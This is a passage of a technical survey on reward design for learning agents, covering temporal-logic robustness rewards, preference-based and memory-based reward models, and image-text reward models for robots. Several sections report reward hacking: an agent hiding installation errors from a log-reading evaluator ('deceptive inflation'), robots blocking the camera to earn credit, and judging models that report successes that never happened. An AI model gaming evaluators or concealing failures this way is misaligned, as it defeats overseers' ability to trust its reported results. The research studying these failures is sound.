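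They tested their algorithm on a simulated car that had to visit three goals in order while avoiding an obstacle. The algorithm learned faster and ended with a better policy than the earlier one, which used unsmoothed robustness. On a simpler task with one goal, the two did about equally well. The algorithms differed in more than the smoothing, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from smoothing.

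Smoothing makes the sign of the score a less reliable guide to whether a run met the rule. Each approximation can be off by up to (log n)/β, where n is the number of values it combines. With β = 9, the setting for one set of the car results, the error can reach only 0.12 for three parts but 0.59 for an "eventually" over 200 steps. A run that never quite reaches its goal could therefore get a positive score. Li, Ma and Belta trained on the smoothed score but judged the results with the original.

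Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, looked for a replacement that keeps the sign exact. They call the hidden-progress problem "shadowing". When a rule is broken, their score for several parts joined by "and" is

m × Σ e^((1+ν)gᵢ) / Σ e^(νgᵢ), where gᵢ = (xᵢ − m)/m.

Here m is the smallest margin, which is negative, and gᵢ is 0 for the worst part and more negative for better ones. Larger values of ν bring the score closer to the plain minimum. When all the margins are positive, the score is a weighted average that gives the smallest margins the most weight. The table compares the three methods on a task with three parts.

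| Margins of the three parts | Minimum | Smoothed minimum (β = 9) | Varnai and Dimarogonas (ν = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, −1 | −1 | −1.12 | −1 |
| −0.5, −1, −1 | −1 | −1.08 | −0.96 |
| −0.5, −0.5, −1 | −1 | −1.00 | −0.88 |
| −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5, −1, −1 | −1 | −1.08 | −1.00 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 | 0.1 |

In the last row, all three parts succeed but the smoothed minimum is negative. The new score avoids that error but, oddly, improving the first part from −0.5 to 5 lowers the score from −0.96 to −1.00.

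Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that any score with six properties they considered desirable must sometimes fall when a part improves. The six properties are: (1) the score's sign should show whether the rule was met; (2) parts with equal margins should score that margin, and their order should not matter; (3) the score should change smoothly, except where parts tie for worst; (4) when all parts are equal, improving any one should raise the score; (5) the score should lie between the smallest and largest margins; and (6) multiplying all the margins by a positive number should multiply the score by the same number.

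Their experiment used a simulated robot that had to keep visiting two nearby regions, each at least once every four seconds. They trained it 25 times with each score. Among successful runs, the new score produced a policy that satisfied the rule 20–25% sooner than the plain minimum did. But when the robot had no extra guidance towards the right timing, only 60% of runs with the new score found a feasible solution, against 84% with the minimum. The remaining runs settled on a route the robot was too slow to complete. With even weak guidance, every run succeeded with either score.

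Varnai and Dimarogonas also tested the score from *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), which uses averages and so gives more credit for improving any one part. Learning with this score succeeded in 48% of runs without guidance and 28% with weak guidance. Credit for partial progress can speed up learning, but they suspect that this score gives too much credit for large improvements in single parts, which draws the learner towards solutions that do well on some parts and can't satisfy the rest.

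### Centimetres against gripper units

Taking a minimum only makes sense if the inputs are on similar scales. Baxter's gripper position runs from 0 to 100, while distances in metres are mostly below 1. If the gripper is 10 units too far open and the arm is 0.3 metres from where it should be, the minimum of −10 and −0.3 is −10. The robot could end up adjusting only the gripper, because moving the arm would earn it no credit.

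*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) calls this the "scale problem". The paper is about testing, where a program searches for inputs that make a system break its rules. Its example is a formula that mentions both engine speed and road speed. Engine speeds run into the thousands, much larger numbers than road speeds, so the choice of units affects how well the search works.

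Li and colleagues rescaled the gripper's margins by hand to match the others. Multiplying a margin by a positive number keeps its sign, so it doesn't change whether a run meets the rule, but it can change which of two failed runs counts as better. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) uses each signal's range to rescale robustness to between 0 and 1, and notes that a run with a lower rescaled score may not be closer to breaking the rule in absolute terms. The score of Varnai and Dimarogonas doesn't fix the mismatch in scale either, because it handles multiplying every margin by the same number, and here only one part has the wrong scale.

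Someone therefore has to decide how many centimetres of arm error are as bad as a given gripper error. Using robustness as the reward removes the coefficients, but choosing the units involves some of the same decisions.

### A reward at every step

The toast robot received one number for each 100-step attempt. That number doesn't show which steps were responsible for it, and this problem gets worse as tasks get longer.

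*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a monitor that calculates a score during the run. The labeller gives each basic fact a value from 0 to 1 instead of true or false. "Not p" becomes 1 minus the value of p, while "and" and "or" still take the minimum and maximum. Using values from 0 to 1 also puts all the parts on one scale, though the designer has to choose how each measurement maps onto it.

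The new monitor works like a reward machine but adds registers, which can store any number. For "eventually at the goal", one register holds the highest label so far. If the labels are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, the register holds 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. At each step, the monitor gives a reward equal to the register's current value times a weight. "Always" uses a running minimum, and "until" combines a running minimum with a running maximum. The number of monitor states grows in proportion to the length of the formula.

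Giving the agent the register's value as reward at every step changes what it maximises. Suppose a run lasts ten steps. An agent that gets 90% of the way at once and stays there collects a total reward of 9. An agent that makes no progress for five steps and then fully reaches the goal collects 5, although only the second agent finished the task. Designers often want to reward speed, but this reward mixes speed and partial progress with completion.

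As with a reward machine, the agent needs to see the monitor's memory as well as the environment's state. Adalat and Belardinelli's definition of the monitor's state leaves out the register values, although the reward depends on them. Their proof that the agent needs no memory of its own works only if the agent also sees those values.

Once the agent breaks a safety rule, the monitor ignores every other rule and gives a fixed reward, either zero or negative, for the rest of the run. A car that has run a red light can't make up for it by driving well afterwards. The designer has to choose the fixed reward carefully because many of the test tasks penalize the agent by 1 for each step, and if the reward were zero, the agent could end that penalty by breaking a safety rule.

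Adalat and Belardinelli tested their monitors in 12 standard small environments. They measured average task completion over training, using a score hidden from the agent. The graded monitors did better than pass-or-fail monitors in 11 of the 12. The largest gap was on Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part pendulum up to a target height. Average completion there was 95% with the graded monitor and 5% with the pass-or-fail one. But the graded monitor also rewarded upward speed, which may explain some of the gap.

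The graded monitors did less well against the environments' own hand-made rewards, which did better in nine of the 12 environments, sometimes by a lot. In a task where the agent had to save a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, agents trained on the hand-made reward averaged 61%, against 29% with the graded monitor. Some hand-made rewards used information that the monitors didn't have. The graded monitors did clearly better in two environments and tied in the remaining one.

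Graded scores help only if the basic facts come in degrees. In three of the grid worlds, both kinds of monitor used yes-or-no labels, and their results were within about three percentage points of each other. The rule "get approval before deleting" is similar, since there is no obvious sense in which an agent nearly got approval. Robustness therefore adds little to a plain verdict on that rule unless someone defines a measure of partial success.

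### Rewarding the change in robustness

The program can also spread out the reward by calculating the robustness of each prefix and rewarding only the change since the last step, which avoids rewarding the same progress repeatedly. In the four-step run above, the robustness of the prefixes is −7, −3, 1 and 1, so the robot receives 4 for the second step, 4 for the third and nothing for the fourth. The total is 8, which is the final robustness minus the robustness at the start. Since the robot can't affect the starting value, a higher total always means a higher final robustness.

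Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, built a training method on this idea. A temporal behaviour tree has STL formulas at its leaves and joins them with a few kinds of node. A sequence node cuts the run in two and requires the first piece to satisfy one child and the second to satisfy the other. Its robustness is calculated at the best place to cut, and trying every cut can be slow on long runs. A parallel node requires at least a given number of its children to succeed. Other nodes handle alternatives and repetitions.

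Rewarding changes creates a new problem with safety rules. After the robot enters a forbidden area, the running minimum can't rise, so the reward for that rule stays at zero unless the robot goes deeper, and the robot has no reason to leave. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore subtract a penalty at every step in violation, proportional to how bad the violation is. To deal with hidden progress, they also reward changes in every child of a parallel node. Like the reward shaping used with reward machines, this doesn't change which run is best.

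They proved a guarantee about the combined reward. Let U be the final robustness, scaled and discounted, minus the safety penalties. The total discounted reward of any run equals U minus a constant that depends only on the starting state. A run that breaks the rule has a U of at most 0, and no run has more than some maximum U*. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

probability of satisfying the rule ≥ (average U) / U*.

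Any policy that earns the highest possible reward satisfies the rule every time if the environment has no randomness, the agent has finitely many actions, and every starting state allows some run with a positive U.

With randomness, the guarantee is much weaker. Suppose one policy always satisfies the rule with U = 1, while another satisfies it 90% of the time with U = 2 and otherwise fails with a U just below 0. The second has the higher average U, about 1.8, so training favours it. If U* is 2, the formula guarantees only that the first policy succeeds at least half the time, though it always succeeds. Any method that maximises average robustness can favour wide margins over reliability.

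The guarantee also concerns the best policy, which the learner may not find. It assumes the learning algorithm and the reward use the same discount. By default, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner used 0.995 for the algorithm and 1 for the reward. When they set both to 0.995, success on their hardest task fell from 64% to zero.

In that task, a point moving on a plane had to reach a target while avoiding hazards. Training with plain robustness rewards, without the new penalty or a curriculum, never succeeded. The full method trains on the leaves of the tree first and then on larger and larger parts. Without this curriculum, the method succeeded 37% of the time, and without the safety penalty it never did. The extra reward for hidden progress did not affect the main results, because the default settings switched it off whenever a parallel node included a safety rule, and no other tested task had a parallel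 node. Switching it on made no clear difference.

On easier tasks in a small grid, such as visiting a red cell and then a blue one, agents trained with plain robustness rewards succeeded in nearly every run, while agents given a reward of 1 for completing the task succeeded in 2%. The graded score was enough to teach the agent the right order. Combining a goal with a hazard was harder, even for the full method. Of 20 training runs on the plane, eight produced a policy that satisfied the rule at least 90% of the time, and two produced a policy that never satisfied it. In all 12 runs below 90%, the most common weak point was avoiding the hazards.

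## Learning a reward from people's verdicts on whole runs

To write the coffee formulas and the toast rule, somebody had to specify exactly what the robot should do. Often nobody can do this. For example, most people would recognise a good backflip, but few could define one by its joint angles. An alternative is to have people judge examples of behaviour, train a model to predict their judgements, and use the model's output as the reward.

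In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this work for neural networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. Their system ran three processes at once. An agent practised, and a standard algorithm adjusted its policy to earn more of the reward predicted by a second network, the reward model. A person watched pairs of one-to-two-second clips from the practice and chose the better clip, declared a tie or skipped the pair. The reward model learned from these choices.

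The reward model gives a number r̂ to each single step, based on what the agent observes and does at that step. The person's choices are about clips, though, so the method adds up r̂ over each clip to get totals R₁ and R₂, and assumes that

probability of preferring clip 1 = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which resembles the rating system in chess. If two clips have equal totals, the person has a 50% chance of choosing either one, and if one clip's total is 2 higher, the chance of choosing it is 88%. Training adjusts r̂ to make the person's choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

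With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. In the best-known result, a one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. A backflip is a sequence of movements, but a reward for single steps was enough to teach it. This is probably because the state already contains the history that matters, as with the "approved" flag. The angles and speeds of the robot's parts at a single step show whether it is partway through a backward rotation.

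### What two seconds leave out

The Atari raters were told, "Don't worry about how the agent got into the situation it is in". That is sensible if the aim is to learn a reward for single steps, but it excludes most of what this report is about. A two-second clip of a deletion looks the same whether or not somebody approved it a minute earlier. Even in a simple game like Qbert, the agent trained with human feedback never learned to beat the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that the short clips were too confusing to judge.

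Longer clips would let the person see the approval, but the model would still score each step separately and add up the scores. Suppose a person compares approve-then-delete with approve-then-idle, and idle-then-idle with idle-then-delete, equally often, and always prefers the first of each pair. In both comparisons the totals differ only by *d*, the score for a deletion. The first comparison pushes *d* up and the second pushes it down. The best fit is *d* = 0, so the model gives each option in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, however much data it gets. If nine-tenths of the comparisons involve approved deletions, the best fit is *d* = log 9, or about 2.2. The model then rewards every deletion, approved or not, so an agent trained on it has no reason to ask first.

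Christiano and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that a reward model could instead read the whole sequence of observations, using a recurrent network. But adding up step rewards has remained common. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), which asks people for the reasons behind their choices, still uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit a reward for single steps.

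### A reward model with memory

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, dropped the assumption that evaluators judge each step independently. In their model, an evaluator watches a run from start to finish and carries a hidden state h, which changes as the run goes on:

score of the run = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

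Here s is the environment's state, a is the action, and δ is the rule for updating h. The score is still a sum, but each term can now depend on everything that came before. A reward machine has the same structure, but here a program has to learn R and δ from the scores.

They treated this as multiple-instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which the training labels apply to groups of items, called bags, and not to the individual items, called instances. Here a run is a bag, its steps are the instances, and the run's score is the label.

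To represent h they used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that updates a list of numbers after each step. They tried three designs:

- The *total predictor* reads the run and predicts its score from the final memory. To get a reward for one step, it subtracts its prediction before the step from its prediction after it.
- The *step predictor* computes a reward from the memory at each step and adds these up.
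- The *step predictor with a shortcut* also passes the current step directly to the part that computes the reward, so the memory only has to store the past.

The baseline was a network with no memory, which scored each step separately and added up the results.

They tested the models on five tasks. In the first four, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps and earns rewards in a treasure zone, but its recorded state contains only its position. The fifth is a modified Lunar Lander, a standard test in which the agent steers a landing craft. The table gives the mean squared error in predicting run scores, averaged over ten repeats.

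| Task | What the reward depends on | No memory | Step predictor with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | The treasure costs 1 per step until step 50, then pays 1 | 130.8 | 0.6 |
| Moving | The treasure zone slides left and right | 22.2 | 5.3 |
| Key | The treasure pays only after the agent has fetched a key | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Charger | The treasure pays more if the agent has charged for longer | 7.8 | 0.1 |
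| Lunar Lander | The craft must spend 50 steps on the pad, then take off and hover | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The Lunar Lander figures use rescaled rewards and cover only the best five of the ten repeats, because many of the others got stuck early in training.

Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards and let them see the reward model's memory. Agents trained with the shortcut design did best of the three. On Timer and Lunar Lander, they beat agents given both the true reward and the true hidden state. Agents given the true reward but not the hidden state did poorly, as the theory of reward machines would predict.

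All the labels came from a program with access to the true reward, not from people. The program also gave each run an exact numerical score, which most people could not provide. Christiano and colleagues had found that people compare clips much more consistently than they score them. As a partial check, Early and colleagues swapped some of the labels between runs. On the four navigation tasks, with one exception, they had to swap at least 30% before the shortcut design did as badly as the memoryless network did with perfect labels. But this tested only random errors, and people's errors may follow a pattern.

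The learned memory could also be wrong. In one test on the Key task, the agent went straight to the treasure without the key and stayed there. After a while, the model's memory drifted into the region that represented having the key, and the model began to give rewards. The training data probably contained very few runs with a long stay at the treasure and no key, so the model had learned to associate a long stay with having the key. This is the same problem as the faulty "approved" flag, but it is harder to check because nobody wrote this flag by hand.

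### One verdict, many explanations

Suppose evaluators have scored two kinds of run, giving 1 to approve-then-delete and 0 to idle-then-idle. The 1 could be for the approval, for the deletion, or only for the two together in that order, and all three explanations fit the scores perfectly. An agent trained on the first explanation would collect approvals and might never delete anything, while an agent trained on the second would delete without asking.

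More varied runs can settle the question. If idle-then-delete gets −1 and approve-then-idle gets 0, no sum of separate scores fits the verdicts, which leaves only the explanation that depends on order.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) reviews a theorem showing that if people see everything and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, unlimited comparisons between all possible runs determine every run's total reward, up to a constant. The comparisons don't determine the rewards of single steps, but the best policy depends only on the totals, so this ambiguity would be harmless if people had judged every kind of run. In practice they judge a small sample, and how the reward model accounts for that sample determines how it scores all other runs.

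The experiments of Early and colleagues show that a model can predict run scores well but single-step rewards badly. On Timer, the total predictor had an error of about 3 on run scores, against 131 for the memoryless network, but its error on single steps was about 102, against 0.2. Its step rewards always add up to its predicted total, but every training run lasted 100 steps, so training did not constrain its predictions for shorter prefixes. On Lunar Lander, the shortcut design cut the error on run scores by nearly four-fifths compared with the memoryless network, but its error on single steps was only about 2% lower.

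Language models that check solutions to problems can show the same gap. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training models to judge whether a whole solution is right, then testing whether they can find the faulty step. The two abilities generally improved together, though less so on agent tasks than in mathematics. One weaker model quickly got better at judging whole solutions, but later in training it got worse at judging steps. The paper suggests that the model had learned a shortcut for predicting whether a solution would turn out wrong.

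If the score really is a sum, the problem becomes much easier. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied an agent that sees only the total reward at the end of each run, along with the states it visited and the actions it took. One total doesn't reveal the separate rewards, but many totals form a set of simultaneous equations. If two corridor steps and one kitchen step score 4, and one of each scores 3, then a corridor step is worth 1 and a kitchen step 2. With noisy scores, the program looks for the rewards r that minimise

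Σ (visits in the run · r − score of the run)² + λ‖r‖²,

where the last term keeps the estimates from becoming extreme. Before each run, a practical version of the algorithm adds random noise to its estimates and acts as if they were correct, which makes the agent explore. Efroni and colleagues proved that its total shortfall from the best policy over K runs grows roughly as √K, so the average shortfall per run shrinks towards zero.

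They left scores that aren't sums to future work, suggesting that the method could extend to scores that apply a curve to the sum. A curve that always rises still wouldn't cover the approval example, because it would leave the ranking of runs unchanged. The sum assumption is popular with good reason, however. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) points out that without any such structure, an agent might have to try every possible run.

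Other theorists assume a different structure. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) gave an efficient algorithm for learning from a single "good" or "bad" label per run, provided the labels follow a parametric model with unknown parameters. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) allows more than two grades and assumes that a known list of features describes each run. Including "deleted without approval" in that list solves the approval problem, but somebody has to think of including it, so part of the work of writing a rule remains.

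Even when a run's score is the sum of its step rewards, researchers are still working out how much harder it is to learn from one label per run than from a reward at each step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) argues that learning from outcomes is not inherently harder. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives an example, with only two actions and deterministic transitions, where learning from outcomes needs more data because a single number per run carries less information than step rewards. The two results are compatible if the amount of extra data is moderate.

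### Preferences that depend on history

Later reward models mostly replace the LSTM with a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. Like Christiano and colleagues' model, the one in *Preference Transformer* (2023) learns from comparisons, but it computes each step's reward from everything in the clip up to that step. It also gives the steps different weights, so one critical moment can determine the verdict.

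Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, used a similar design for numerical scores and found that it consistently beat earlier methods on simulated movement tasks. Here too, a program computed the scores, combining ordinary step rewards in one of three ways: adding up their squares (keeping the signs), squaring their sum, or giving most weight to the largest. The experiments show that the model can handle scores that aren't plain sums. They don't test whether it can learn a rule about order, because reordering the step rewards wouldn't change any of the scores.

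*RLAF* (2025) accounts for the order of events. Its preferences come from a finite automaton (like a reward machine, but without the rewards) that compares segments of runs according to the task. Agents trained this way often did better than agents trained with reward machines. However, somebody has to write the automaton, so the method doesn't help with behaviour that people can recognise but not define.

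Human verdicts bring complications that a program's verdicts don't. *PrefMoE* (2026) notes that large preference datasets rarely come from one consistent source, and describes a model that combines several sets of criteria instead of fitting one set to everyone. Researchers also disagree about what people are judging. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) contrasts the view that people add up the rewards in a clip with the view that they judge how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones.

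Memory also affects verdicts. According to the peak-end rule in psychology, people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses this idea to learn from the moments when a person steps in to correct a robot. One version assumes that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse before the correction. The other assumes that it improved to a peak and then declined, and estimates when the peak occurred. Either way, one correction yields many comparisons between earlier and later moments.

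A reward model with memory can learn such biases along with people's real preferences about order. In Early and colleagues' equations, h can stand for a fact about the world, such as whether the agent has the key, or for the evaluator's mood, and the mathematics is the same. If people rate runs with good endings too highly, an agent trained on a perfectly fitted model will learn to save its effort for the end. The designer can't tell from the scores alone whether people care about the ending or just remember it better.

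### Evaluators who can't see everything

In the work described so far, the evaluators saw all the relevant facts, and the difficulty was building a model that retains them. Lang and colleagues studied the other defect, missing information. Their evaluator reads a log of the whole run, but the log omits some of what happened.

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent has to install software and can redirect its error messages so they never reach the log. A successful installation always leaves a message. If the log has no message, the evaluator doesn't know whether the agent skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error. They assume that the evaluator averages over these possibilities and then compares runs according to the Bradley-Terry model.

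Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and that a success is worth 10, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and a skipped installation 0. Installing openly is then worth 2.5 on average, and hiding errors is worth 2. But if the evaluator thinks an empty log has only a 10% chance of concealing a failure, they will score a hidden failure at −0.6 on average. Hiding errors then scores 4.7, so training favours it. Installing openly would score higher only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

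Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The agent makes the evaluator overestimate its runs more than the best policy would, and gets a higher apparent score. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, where the agent gives up real value to stop the evaluator from underestimating it. In their second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the evaluator is too suspicious of empty logs, the agent learns to produce long, detailed logs that the evaluator would rather not read. They proved that when each state always produces the same observation, training that ignores the missing information leads to at least one of these problems whenever it prefers a suboptimal policy to an optimal one.

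Lang and colleagues tested whether the learner could correct for what the evaluator can't see, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. The corrected version found the best policy in three of four settings where ordinary training had failed, although they attributed one success to luck.

The remaining failure occurs because the comparisons stay the same under any change to the runs' values that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible log. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors, so the comparisons determine only an average value for the two cases. A reward model could value success with hiding very highly, and success without it correspondingly less, and still predict every choice correctly. An agent trained on that reward model would hide errors, even though the learner's model of the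 evaluator was perfect.

More comparisons of the same logs won't help, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining many low-effort judgements based on logs with a few high-effort ones based on full information. In the installation example, it would be enough to show the evaluator the commands as well as their output, because the evaluator could then see whether the agent redirected its errors.

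## Robots and video generators scored frame by frame

A robot may need thousands of practice runs, and people can't score all of them. Many researchers therefore use a pretrained model to score them. It takes a camera image and a description of the task in ordinary language, and returns a number that serves as the reward.

The best-known model of this kind, CLIP, consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and the other turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Its developers trained the networks on captioned images, so that an image and a fitting caption get vectors that point in similar directions. To score a frame, a program calculates the cosine of the angle between the frame's vector u and the description's vector v:

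similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the description is "a humanoid robot standing upright", a frame of a standing robot should score higher than a frame of a robot lying on the floor. Nobody has to measure joint angles or write a formula. But each score depends on a single frame, so summing these scores has the same defect as in the file-deletion example.

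### A humanoid that has to get up

A humanoid lying face down has to kneel, crouch and rise before it can stand. *Subgoals as Compass* (Choi, Jeong and Han, 2026) uses this task to show why rewarding similarity to the final pose gives a learner little guidance. A robot that gets onto its knees or into a crouch scores about the same as one that stays on the floor. A learner that starts with random movements is very unlikely to stand up by luck, and until it does, the reward doesn't show which attempts were better.

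Their remedy is to divide the task into ordered stages and label a few example frames for each. The program compares a new frame with the examples and with a short description of each stage, then calculates the probability pₙ that the frame belongs to stage n. The reward is

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_N p_N,

where later stages have larger weights. Suppose lying, kneeling, crouching, rising and standing have weights 0 to 4. A frame that is 70% likely to show crouching and 30% likely to show rising then earns 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3. If a frame isn't close enough to any of the examples, it earns nothing, which should stop the robot from collecting rewards for strange views that the program can't classify.

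For the humanoid, the researchers took ten stages with ten example frames each from a single motion-capture recording. The program identified the stages of other frames correctly, and the reward rose steadily as the robot got up. But when they trained a policy from camera images, the humanoid never learned to get up. They blame frames that looked like the examples without showing progress, and the huge number of movements the robot had to explore. The test on the recording couldn't reveal the first problem, because failed attempts early in training look quite different from a successful demonstration.

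The method did work in DoorKey, a small grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. With 20 stages and two labelled example images for each, the agent succeeded almost every time within a million steps. It took longer to reach a similar success rate with a reward based on exact distances, which the camera images don't contain. The agent learned nothing useful when rewarded for similarity to a description of the final goal, or for a weighted sum of similarities to descriptions of all the subgoals, so listing the subgoals in order was not enough. The successful method also had the labelled images, which helped it distinguish frames that look very alike.

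In this method, only the weights reflect the order of the stages. The reward still depends on one frame, so a humanoid falling through a crouch gets the same reward for that frame as one rising through it. This is fine if the frame shows everything that matters. In DoorKey, the picture shows whether the key is still on the floor and the door is shut, which serves the same purpose as the "approved" flag. Accounting for an event that leaves no visible trace would require some form of memory.

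### A reward model that reads recent frames

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) gives its reward model some of the trajectory's history. At each step, the model receives the goal in words, the first frame, the most recent frames and its own previous estimate of progress. It writes a short explanation of what has changed and then a progress score from −100 to 100. The program limits this score to a fixed range and rescales it to get the reward.

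The researchers tested SOLE-R1 on 40 tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, in four simulators and on a real robot. Each robot began with random movements and received no demonstrations and no reward other than the judging model's. With SOLE-R1 as the judge, robots succeeded at least 50% of the time on 24 tasks, compared with seven tasks for GPT-5 and five for Gemini. The latter two are general-purpose models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Size doesn't explain SOLE-R1's lead, because it has only about 8 billion parameters.

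The models also failed in different ways. With GPT-5 and Gemini, the robots mostly learned to earn high scores without doing the task (reward hacking). For example, a robot could get credit for lifting an object by blocking the camera's view of it. SOLE-R1 more often detected that the robot had failed, but its rewards were too flat or noisy to learn from. Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 runs by hand and classified each failure by its main cause.

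| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Couldn't determine an object's state from the available views | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Gave credit because the scene looked nearly finished | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Reported a success that hadn't happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The first two rows are largely cases of missing information, which more memory wouldn't supply. A button press may happen between two of the frames the model receives, or it may flip a switch without visibly changing the scene.

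The model's memory is also limited. Once an event drops out of the window of recent frames, the model can use only the first frame and its last progress score. Suppose a robot has to press two buttons in either order, and neither stays down. A score halfway up the scale may indicate that the robot has pressed one button, but not which one.

The training labels also do little to make the model use earlier frames. In the simulated videos, the progress label is based on the current distances between the gripper, the object and the goal. In the real videos, it is based on elapsed time, so a frame halfway through a successful recording is labelled half done. To create setbacks, Schroeder and colleagues played some segments backwards, but each frame kept its original label. This teaches the model that progress can fall, but a model that looked at each frame alone would still usually get the label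 right. Such labels suit a task like opening a drawer, where only the result counts, but they are poor training for judging "rinse the cup before filling it", because a full cup looks the same whether or not it was rinsed first.

Elapsed time is a common label for progress because it requires no human labeling, although it counts a pause as progress. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models on frames from 24 sources this way. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained model's progress estimate was within 0.2 of the label 51% of the time, up from 42% before training. A second model, which chose the later of two frames, improved from a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.30, or from about 63% to 65% correct. These figures are modest, but robots that had already learned from demonstrations improved when trained on the rewards. A noisy evaluator can still be useful if its errors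 average out and the robot doesn't learn to exploit them.

### Rules extracted from a video

*Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) uses an image-and-text model only before training, to write rules. A separate monitor then keeps track of what has happened.

The model first receives a video of somebody doing the task. It lists the events and their order, using a fixed vocabulary that includes *near*, *grasped*, *released*, *at goal* and *static*. If the vocabulary has no word for something important, the model has to report the gap instead of inventing a term. A second query turns this list into temporal-logic formulas without looking at the video again. For pushing a cube to a target, one of the seven formulas is

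◇(toward_goal ∧ ◇(at_goal ∧ ◇static)),

with a time limit on each ◇. The cube has to move towards the target, be at the target and come to rest, in that order.

At this point the formulas contain no numbers. The program can't use the video to set how close counts as *near*, or how long a stage may take, because a person's hand and a robot's gripper differ too much. Instead, it gets these values from recordings in which the robot itself succeeded. It uses 70% of the recordings to set the numbers, then checks each formula on the rest and keeps the formula if about nine in ten of those recordings satisfy it. All seven cube-pushing formulas passed.

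The reward has two parts. For short formulas, the program calculates robustness, the margin by which the robot meets or breaks a rule, over a window of recent steps. It rescales each result to between −1 and 1, then averages the results. Rescaling stops one formula from dominating the average because of its units, but averaging lets a good margin on one rule offset a violation of another.

The second part covers the whole task. Like a small reward machine with deadlines, a monitor tracks how many of the K stages the robot has reached in order and on time, and gives a reward of 1/K for each new one. Each stage gives its reward only once, so the robot can't get more by pushing the cube back and forth across the target. SOLE-R1 instead gives the current progress estimate as a reward at every step, so a robot can keep collecting a moderate reward by hovering near a handle.

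Atasever and colleagues compared their method with each task's hand-made reward and with Text2Reward, in which a language model writes the reward program from a description. In the table, the first number is the percentage of 128 test runs in which the robot succeeded at any point. The second is the percentage in which the task was still complete at the end.

| Task | Hand-made reward | Text2Reward | Video2STL |
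|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two cubes | 73 / 52 | 98 / 96 | 98 / 95 |
| Place a sphere | 55 / 55 | failed | 91 / 75 |
| Stand a peg upright | 98 / 47 | 97 / 50 | 59 / 5 |
| Average, including cube pushing | 81.5 / 59.5 | 65.0 / 42.3 | 85.8 / 67.0 |

The peg task shows that a rule with the right structure can fail because of one number. The benchmark counts a peg as upright even if the robot is still holding it. The rule from the video was stricter because it also required the robot to release the peg and the peg to stay still. But the program counted the peg as upright at tilts of up to 15.9 degrees, and the peg falls over at 11.8. A robot could therefore meet the upright condition while holding the peg at an angle where it would fall, and then let go. The researchers could trace the fault to a number they could read and change, which would be much harder with a neural network that outputs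 only a score.

The rules helped less in a second test, in which a four-legged robot had to walk at a set speed. The robot tracked every speed from 0.3 to 2.1 metres per second in all runs, but a robot trained with Text2Reward did too, and it used about a third as much energy at the lowest speed. Walking has no sequence of stages, so the researchers used only the short formulas in this test.

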